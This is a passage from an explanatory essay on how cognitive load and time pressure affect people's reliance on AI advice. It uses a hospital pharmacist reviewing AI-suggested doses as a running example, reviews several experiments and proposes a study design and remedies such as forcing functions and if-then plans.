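Recent experiments with AI advice leave the same gap. For example, both Hua and colleagues and Shaw and Nave limited people's time but did not teach them where the AI makes errors. Another AI experiment may have combined such teaching with cognitive load or a deadline.

Yunshu Cao (2026) registered a trial in August, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, that comes closer in one respect, because it will vary both the difficulty of a task and whether the AI's recommendation is correct. Cao plans to recruit about 600 people, half in China and half in the United States, and give each of them eight reasoning and decision problems. The main outcome is whether the final answer is right, and participants will also rate their confidence. The registry lists the trial as in development, with an end date in February 2027.

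Lower accuracy on hard problems does not necessarily mean that people rely more on the AI. Suppose they adopt its answer 40% of the time, whatever the difficulty, and otherwise use their own, which is right for 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones. When the AI is wrong, their accuracy will be 54% on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, even though they follow the AI equally often on both.

Comparing correct with incorrect recommendations gives a better indication. When the AI is right, the same people will score 94% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones. The difference that the AI's correctness makes is 40 points at both levels, which is exactly how often they follow it. If that difference turned out to be larger for hard problems, it would be evidence that difficulty makes people rely on the AI more. (The calculation assumes that people are no better at spotting wrong recommendations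 than right ones.)

Even a clear result would leave the fourth premise untested. The registered design includes no lesson about where the AI errs, and the AI's correctness follows a pseudorandom schedule, so people couldn't learn a pattern in advance. The design also makes the problems themselves harder rather than adding a second task or a deadline, so it can't show what happens when a call from a ward interrupts an ordinary case.

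### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment could resemble the pharmacist's afternoon. Each participant would review 80 doses suggested by an AI, 20 of them for kidney patients. The AI would get 4 of those 20 wrong and 2 of the other 60, close to the error rates at her hospital. Everyone would learn how accurate the AI is overall, but only half would learn that most of its errors involve kidney patients. They would have to pass a short quiz on this, preferably a day or more before the task.

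Tones would sound throughout. Half of the people in each group would have to count the high ones, while the others could ignore them. There would be no time limit, so that counting would tax working memory without adding time pressure.

The researchers would record a check whenever a participant opened the lab results that reveal whether the dose is right. They would also record overrides and, ideally, eye movements. *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) studied both failure detection and scanning for automation whose reliability depends on context. Checks are more informative than accepted errors because each participant sees only four wrong doses for kidney patients but makes 80 decisions about whether to check.

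The group that doesn't learn the region is essential because anyone with medical training might look more carefully at kidney patients even without a warning about the AI. The effect of the warning is the difference in selectivity between the two groups, and the main question is how much of that difference remains when people have to count tones.

The experimenters also need to choose the stakes carefully, because skipping checks can be reasonable. With a loss of 100 per error, a check during the pharmacist's busy hour was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 40%. Neither group of patients reached that threshold, so skipping both would not show that load had stopped the pharmacist from using knowledge of the AI's errors. If the loss were 300 and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be about 13%. It would then make sense to check kidney patients' doses, which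 are wrong 20% of the time, and skip the others. The experimenters could set the accuracy bonus to put the threshold between the two groups' error rates, after measuring how long checks take and how often they succeed while people count tones.

After the last dose, participants would say where the AI makes most of its mistakes and then sort some new cases by how risky its advice would be. These questions would come last because asking them earlier would remind participants of the warning. But as Daly's participants showed, people who pass such a test may not have been thinking of the warning when it mattered. An extra group could therefore learn the weak spot, count tones and also see a marker beside every kidney patient, so that they wouldn't have to recall the weak spot or notice that a patient belongs to it.

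Suppose participants who know the region and don't have to count tones check 90% of the kidney patients' doses and 50% of the others, 48 checks in all, and that counting tones cuts this to 24. The explanations make different predictions about where the remaining checks will go and what else the researchers will find.

| What happens under load | Kidney patients checked | Others checked | Gap | Further evidence |
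|---|---|---|---|---|
| People remember the weak spot but still fall back on a default | 30% | 30% | 0 points | They pass the test, and the marker makes no difference |
| The warning doesn't come to mind | 30% | 30% | 0 points | The marker brings the gap back |
| People remember only that the AI is unreliable | 30% | 30% | 0 points | They give vague answers on the test and reject more advice unchecked for all patients |
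| People save their checks for the weak spot | 75% | 15% | 60 points | They pass the test and check fewer of the other patients |
| People check everything half as often | 45% | 25% | 20 points | The ratio between the two rates stays at 1.8 |

A gap of zero could therefore have three causes, and only the extra measures can distinguish them. If people check everything half as often, the gap halves but the ratio stays the same, so the researchers should decide before the experiment whether to measure selectivity by the gap or the ratio.

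Researchers should also be careful about excluding people who fail the knowledge test. Counting tones might make people forget the warning, so the exclusions could remove more of the people affected by load. Reporting the results with and without the exclusions would show whether they change the findings.

The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If the gap between the two checking rates has a standard deviation of 25 points across people, about 50 people in each of the four main groups would give an 80% chance of detecting that load had halved a 40-point gap. With 10 people per group, as in Daly's experiment, load would have to reduce the gap by about 44 points, more than the whole gap, to give the same chance of detection.

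The researchers could also test deadlines by replacing the tones with a single time limit for all 80 doses, so that people could still choose to spend more time on the kidney patients.

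## Ways to protect checking when people are busy

A hospital could try to help its pharmacist without knowing exactly why she stops checking kidney patients' doses when she is busy. It could make the check quicker, set aside time for it, give her a stronger motive to do it, or remove the need to remember the warning. A good remedy would reduce overreliance without making her reject many more correct doses or spend much more time. Researchers have tested several remedies with AI advice, but mostly on people who had no deadline and nothing else to do.

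The simplest remedy is to make checks quicker. For example, the software could show the kidney value and the matching line of the dosing table beside each suggested dose, which might cut a check from 40 seconds to 10. By the rule for when to check, a check in the busy hour would then be worthwhile if the chance of an error were above 10%, rather than 40%. The AI gets 20% of kidney patients' doses wrong and 4% of the others, so the pharmacist should then check the kidney patients' doses and skip the rest. She also wouldn't have to remember the warning or turn to the second page. But this only works for simple checks. If a patient is on dialysis and takes nine drugs, the pharmacist still has to work out the dose.

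### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think about a case before they can act on an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI identified that ingredient in 75% of the meals, and in the rest it missed the ingredient and suggested replacing another. Participants had no warning about which meals the AI would get wrong, but they could compare its list of ingredients with the photograph.

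In one forcing design, people answered before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
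|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all the meals did not change significantly. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so these averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad. The three designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment which is best.

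People also tended to dislike the designs that worked, though the evidence is indirect. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, participants rated the forcing designs slightly lower than immediate advice (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), but the difference was not significant. However, the less people liked and trusted a system, the better they performed when the AI was wrong. The dislike was clearest among the half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thinking, who rated the forcing designs 3.44 and immediate advice 3.75, even though forcing reduced their overreliance from 77% to 57%.

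### Forcing someone who is already busy

Forcing designs add effort when people are already busy. The participants rated these designs as more complex than immediate advice but no more mentally demanding, though they had only one task. A 30-second wait for each of the pharmacist's 400 doses would take 200 minutes a week. The wait wouldn't guarantee that she thought about the dose, because she might spend it on the phone and then accept the suggestion anyway. If she had to enter her own dose first, she could type in a guess.

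Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may be the most practical design when they are busy. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people took about as long whether they saw the advice before or after answering. In their own experiment, time pressure also raised overreliance less when people answered first. However, a hurried person may stick to a wrong first answer.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially. If the hospital imposed the 30-second wait only for kidney patients, the waits would total 50 minutes a week and might remind the pharmacist of the warning. But she would still have to wait when she had decided not to check. That helps if she underestimates the harm to patients, but wastes time if she was right to skip the check.

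### Questions about an AI's plan

Forcing can also take the form of a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's drafts for five writing tasks and the plan behind each draft. Three plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Participants had no description of the AI's weak spots and no second task.

After a first look at each draft, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth only clicked to continue.

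Overreliance was lowest with the assumption question and highest with the what-if question. No other difference in overreliance was significant, so the results don't show that either question was better than asking no question. Neither underreliance nor people's ratings of their overall load differed significantly between the groups.

Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. As reported, it implies that people given the assumption question were less accurate than people given no question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), although their unadjusted accuracy was the highest of any group. It also implies that people were more accurate on drafts with errors, where their unadjusted accuracy was lower. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model was predicting inaccuracy. The researchers would need to confirm this, but if it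 was, the assumption question did help.

In interviews with 12 other people, the questions often led participants to return to steps of the plan and source material they had skipped. A specific question might help the pharmacist in the same way. If the software asked what a suggested dose assumed about the patient's kidneys, she would know which page to open.

The effects of such prompts may last after the prompts are removed. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two professional briefs with an AI's help. For the first brief, some participants had to set goals and break down the task before the AI wrote a draft. They produced better briefs than the others but found the work more demanding and the AI less helpful. Their second briefs, written without the prompts, were also better.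 A hospital might therefore use such prompts in quiet hours to build habits for busy ones. But participants wrote both briefs in one session, and the experiment measured the quality of the writing, not whether people caught the AI's errors.

### Advice on request or after a disagreement

Holding back advice can reduce overreliance, but people may then miss correct advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked online participants whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often or on which pairs.

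In the first experiment, 80 people saw the advice automatically for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it for 26.5% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they had to request advice, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and slightly better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement was not significant. They were also more likely to follow advice they had requested, presumably because they requested it when they were unsure. If being busy made people unsure more often, they might request more advice and follow more of the AI's errors.

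Another experiment, with 86 people, tested showing the AI's answer only when it contradicted the participant's own. The table compares this with always showing the answer.

| Share of all pairs | Advice always shown | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong despite the AI's correct advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice they saw | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
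| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference in total errors was not significant. Over all the pairs, people who saw advice only after a disagreement made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong, because they never got a second look at mistakes they shared with the AI. This is the opposite of what Kokje and colleagues conclude, which is that delaying advice can reduce overreliance at the cost of more underreliance. People did resist advice that contradicted them, and kept a wrong first answer 41% of the time when the AI was right.

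Shared mistakes could be a serious problem for the pharmacist. If she forgets to allow for a patient's kidney disease and the AI makes the same error, their doses may match and she will get no warning. She would also have to work out every dose herself, but she would only have to read the AI's suggestion when it differed from hers. In the face experiment, the person's and the AI's answers differed for about 15% of pairs.

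### Dividing a fixed amount of time

For some errors, people need more time rather than an extra step. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) treat anchoring on an AI's answer as a result of limited time. Their first experiment varied how long online workers had for each decision. Based on the results, they designed a way to give more time to cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, and tested it in a second experiment. Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that extra time weakens anchoring and lets people draw more on what they know.

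Suppose the pharmacist has 200 minutes for the week's 400 doses. Suppose also that 40 seconds of checking catches 80% of errors, and that each further 40 seconds catches 80% of those that remain. The chance that an error survives a check of t seconds is then

0.2^(t/40)

To catch as many errors as possible, she should divide her time so that one more second would be equally useful for any patient she checks. The AI errs five times as often on kidney patients, and every 40 seconds of checking cuts the remaining errors to a fifth, so each kidney patient should get 40 seconds more than each of the others. If she has 200 minutes, she should spend 60 seconds on each of the 100 kidney patients and 20 seconds on each of the other 300.

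| Total time | Time per kidney patient | Time per other patient | Kidney errors caught (of 20) | Other errors caught (of 12) | All errors caught (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 minutes | 30 s | 30 s | 14.0 | 8.4 | 22.4 |
| 200 minutes | 60 s | 20 s | 18.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| 200 minutes | 120 s | 0 s | 19.8 | 0 | 19.8 |
| 50 minutes | 7.5 s | 7.5 s | 5.2 | 3.1 | 8.3 |
| 50 minutes | 30 s | 0 s | 14.0 | 0 | 14.0 |

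If she has 200 minutes, spending them all on the error region is worse than giving every patient equal time, because a second minute on a kidney patient adds little. If she has less than about 67 minutes, she should spend them all on the kidney patients. Knowing the error region lets her catch 2.4 more errors when she has 200 minutes and 5.7 more when she has 50, so this knowledge helps her more when she is short of time, provided she can still use it.

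The calculation assumes that even a few seconds of checking has some value. If it takes ten seconds to open the lab results, someone who spends 7.5 seconds on each patient would catch no errors. Extra time also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people spent longer on the cases an AI got wrong but were still less accurate on them than on the others.

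A hospital could put kidney patients' prescriptions in a separate queue, with time set aside for it, so that the pharmacist doesn't have to rely on memory. She would know before opening the first prescription that everyone in the queue was a kidney patient.

### Adapting the advice to the case and the person

Software can also adapt the form of the AI's advice to both the question and the user, as Swaroop and colleagues propose. When the AI is likely to be right, showing its advice immediately can save time without doing much harm. The software could show the pharmacist the AI's suggested dose immediately, except for kidney patients, for whom she would first enter her own.

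Swaroop and colleagues found that how often people overrelied on the AI was a key predictor of how they used different forms of assistance. Software might therefore ask for a first answer more often from people who tend to overrely. Overreliance was only marginally correlated with personality, so a personality questionnaire would probably not identify them. The software would instead have to observe how they respond to wrong advice.

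This takes many observations. Suppose the hospital planted ten wrong suggestions and the pharmacist accepted four. Her estimated overreliance rate would be 40%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 74%. A rate measured on quiet mornings might also be too low for busy afternoons. Swaroop and colleagues present this kind of adaptation as a promising direction for research.

Adapting the advice to the case is easier because the hospital already knows which patients the AI often gets wrong. However, 12 of the 32 weekly errors involve other patients. The pharmacist might miss more of those errors if she came to treat an immediate suggestion as a sign that the dose was safe.

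### Pay and immediate feedback

People who have time to check may still need a reason to. Shaw and Nave tried to provide one in their third experiment. The 450 participants solved the same kind of tempting puzzles as before, with an optional chatbot. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The others got neither the extra pay nor the feedback. Nobody had a time limit, and the chatbot's errors followed no pattern that participants could have known.

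With pay and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without them. They also followed its correct answers more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. The combination therefore made people better at telling good advice from bad. General suspicion would have made them reject more of the correct answers too.

It didn't stop the chatbot from doing harm. On a puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% with pay and feedback. On puzzles where the chatbot was available but wrong, it rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. People in both groups did worse with a faulty chatbot than without one, and the gap was larger with pay and feedback (19 points against 12). Much of the improvement may have come from people working harder on every puzzle. (Each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the change in the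 gap is uncertain.)

Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so they can't show which one mattered. Pay alone reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. Feedback may also have worked by showing people that the chatbot made mistakes, giving them knowledge as well as motivation. Testing one group with only pay and another with only feedback would help distinguish these effects.

Feedback would be much harder to provide at work. A pharmacist may not learn that a dose was wrong until days later, if at all. The hospital could give her practice cases with immediate answers, like the training in which students saw an aid fail, but these would take time away from real patients. A bonus might make her check a dose she would otherwise have skipped, but the extra check would make the next patient wait longer.

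### If-then plans

The hospital's warning gives the pharmacist a fact about the AI, which she has to turn into an action while she is working. She could instead choose the action in advance with an if-then plan, such as "If the patient has kidney disease, then I recalculate the dose." Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions. The cue is meant to prompt the action with little further thought, much as a well-practised rule would, but without months of practice.

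Some evidence suggests that these plans work under load. In 2001, Veronika Brandstätter, Angelika Lengfelder and Peter Gollwitzer reported four studies of whether such plans help people act promptly when the cue appears. In two of them, students benefited from a plan even while doing a second task. These studies did not involve AI advice, and starting a simple action promptly is much easier than recalculating a dose.

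A plan could help the pharmacist recall the warning, notice that it applies and decide to check. It wouldn't help her with the arithmetic or make it easier to ring the doctor. The plan needs a cue she will see. If a patient's kidney disease appears only on the second page, a better plan might be "If I open a suggested dose, then I look at the kidney value." At five seconds per look, this would take about 33 minutes a week for 400 patients. Recalculating the doses of the 100 kidney patients would take another 67 minutes, at 40 seconds each. Recalculating all 400 doses would take 267 minutes.

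The planned action also matters, because a plan to reject the AI's advice makes sense only where the AI is usually wrong. If the pharmacist rejected the AI's dose for every kidney patient, she would avoid 20 wrong doses a week but also reject 80 correct ones. Recalculating each dose lets her keep the correct ones.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested if-then plans with AI advice. The experiment with 80 doses and tones to count could include such a test. Two of its groups would read the same warning about kidney patients, but one would also turn it into an if-then plan before starting. If the plan protected that group's knowledge, counting tones would narrow the gap between how often they checked kidney patients and other patients less than it did in the group without a plan.
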